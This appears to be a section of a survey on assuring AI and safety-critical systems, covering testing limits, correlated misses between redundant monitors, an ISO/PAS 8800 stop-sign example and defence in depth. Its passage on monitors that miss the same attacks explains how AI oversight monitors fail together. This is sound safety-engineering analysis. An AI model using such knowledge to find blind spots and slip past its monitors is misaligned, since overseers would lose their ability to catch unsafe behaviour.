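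Knowing how a system works can reduce the amount of testing it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe engineers who are 95% confident, from analysing the design, that it contains no dangerous faults. After *n* hours without failure, they can expect about 10*n* more. They can also start with a few copies and set a goal for the first year only. A goal of 100,000 hours, for example, takes 10,000 hours of testing. Each year's operation then supports a larger goal for the next. But the initial confidence comes from understanding the design, so the tenfold gain may not apply to systems with learned components.

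Faster computers can now simulate far more hours than was possible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their argument still held, because other doubts become the main ones as the number of tests grows. A billion simulated hours are of little use if the simulator leaves out the situation that causes the crash, or if the program that checks the results fails to detect the crash.

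A system's clean record doesn't fully carry over after an update, because a repair can introduce a new fault and retraining a neural network can change every weight at once. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it applies to, the parts it depends on and an expiry date. Changing a camera would then invalidate the image tests but not the brake tests. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

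### Monitors that miss the same cases

Adding a second monitor seems an easy way to reach low failure rates, but as with detectors that vote, the benefit depends on how much the misses overlap. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same attacks. In general, for miss rates *a* and *b*, the share that both miss lies between

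max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*)

Srivastava uses these limits and does not assume independence without evidence for it.

Misses can overlap even when separate teams build the monitors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each monitor misses 2% of easy attacks and 82% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

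0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why separately written programs fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Monitors that read the same neural network have an additional reason to fail together. If the network gives a person and a statue the same activations at some layer, every monitor reading that layer will confuse the two. Monitors may also share training examples, including any that are mislabelled, such as role-play that researchers mistook for deception.

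Separate language models also share errors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites evidence that they give the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and finds that published designs rarely give different monitors different sources of evidence. Choosing better monitors doesn't solve this, since *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) finds that monitors become more alike as they improve, which leaves less to gain from combining them. Monitors that use different evidence, such as a radar and a camera or a checksum and a probe, are more likely to catch what the other misses.

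Overlap between monitors' errors also affects the number of false alarms. If a second monitor with the same error rates rechecks the 10,100 alarms and its errors are independent, about 190 alarms remain, of which 90 are real. The reviewer then needs about ten hours instead of 505, but the second monitor dismisses five real alarms. If both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless requests, nearly all the false alarms remain.

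Ordinary testing can't show that programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the rate of joint failures at 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

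At higher rates, engineers can test the second monitor on the attacks that the first one missed. If the first misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 60% of those, the pair misses 6%, whatever the reason for the overlap. Collecting 30 attacks that the first monitor misses takes about 300 attacks in total. If the second monitor catches all 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on its miss rate for such attacks, and so about 1% for the pair. Engineers then have evidence for a figure that they would otherwise have reached by assuming the monitors fail independently.

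### From measurements to a safety argument

The car industry has a specification for combining such evidence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is a weaker claim than the absence of failures. One chapter covers the safety argument, including the kinds of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning.

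Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. The component is a neural network that finds stop signs in camera images, and the argument has five parts:

1. **Safety requirements.** Engineers start from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this they derive that the network must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report no sign in over 99% of frames where there is none.
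2. **Requirements for the network.** They translate these into a mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, of at least 0.90. The network must reach it in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
3. **Data.** About 52,000 images from German roads form the data set. The team removes signs that don't exist in Britain and adds synthetic images where there is too little heavy rain.
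4. **Training.** The team trains many candidate networks, keeps those that meet both requirements, and chooses the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** People who took no part in development assemble new test images, including difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

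Each step needs justification. Average precision combines several kinds of error, so engineers must show that a score of 0.90 implies the system meets the three safety requirements. They must also establish how a haze level of 0.5 compares with real fog.

The 95% requirement has the same weakness as stacked monitors. Safety depends on how the misses cluster, which the per-frame rate doesn't show. A car sees each sign in many frames, so missing 5% of frames does little harm if the misses are spread across signs. But if branches hide one sign in twenty, the network could miss that sign in every frame and still meet the target by detecting the others in every frame.

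Hawkins's example is mostly about evidence from before deployment. It does mention a step that could reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state, and it leaves hardware faults to another part of the safety case. Engineers could use the methods for measuring and intervening to support further claims, each of which rests on an assumption:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that may fail |
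|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images do not lead to unsafe actions | Novelty monitor and a safe response | Future novelties resemble those in the test |
| The car slows down when the network is unsure | Calibrated confidence or prediction sets | New images resemble the calibration images |
| The chip computes what the designers intended | Checksums | The fault affects a multiplication that the chip checks |
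| A missed obstacle does not cause a collision | Separate emergency brake | The brake's own sensor detects the obstacle in time |

### How much to trust the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that high assurance needs a nearly complete understanding of the critical parts, which nobody has for a large neural network. They would therefore rely on the network as little as possible and use defence in depth, with simpler systems guarding more complex ones. Nuclear power stations already work this way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and if both fail, a shutdown system acts that engineers can verify by conventional means.

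Designs for a self-driving car can be ranked by what the guard depends on. A guard that checks actions against the network's own picture of the road can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture. Two different perception systems feeding one picture are better, but provide only weak assurance. Strong assurance needs a back-up without machine learning, such as radar with emergency braking. The learned layers then only need to make emergencies rare enough that this crude back-up seldom acts.

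A system with diverse sensors also has to combine their outputs well. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though its radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The software kept switching between the sensors' classifications, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path.

The National Academies agree that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their training sacrifices accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. But they focus more on improving the component itself, and want each one to reach a verified accuracy throughout its operating conditions, report calibrated uncertainty and have its own novelty detector. Novel cases should then feed back into data collection and retraining. They expect uncertainty measures and runtime monitoring to become more important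 as traditional code checks become insufficient.

The two positions fit together for a car, since better perception reduces the demands on the back-up, but not for a chatbot, which has no equivalent of radar and brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which doesn't reveal whether the user is polishing their own English or disguising plagiarism. Any guard that takes the context into account needs a learned component of its own, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect only weak assurance for general-purpose language models.

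### The case for and against runtime evidence

The main objection is that runtime evidence can never show that a system has no failures. If a monitor raises no alarm for a year, the system may be safe, or the monitor may be unable to detect the way the system fails. Könighofer and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates and outlier detection, like tests, can often reveal only that failures exist. They prefer formal enforcement, which can give strict guarantees.

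Those guarantees have conditions too. A shield's proof covers only the environments in its model, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that any proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product in the real world. Engineers have no proof of the general behaviour of a language model with billions of parameters. The realistic alternatives are tests before release, which cover only the situations somebody thought of, and trust in the developer's methods. Runtime evidence is some of the best available for such systems because it comes from situations that occur in use and accumulates over time, though it can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

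Testing can support more modest claims. If 1,000 cars each drive 300 hours without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 100,000 hours for that version of the software on those roads. When a requirement is stricter than the evidence can support, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: not deploying the system, deploying it while admitting that confidence is limited, or setting a less strict requirement for its first years. The last is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather it were made openly than hidden behind technical evidence that can't support the stricter claim.
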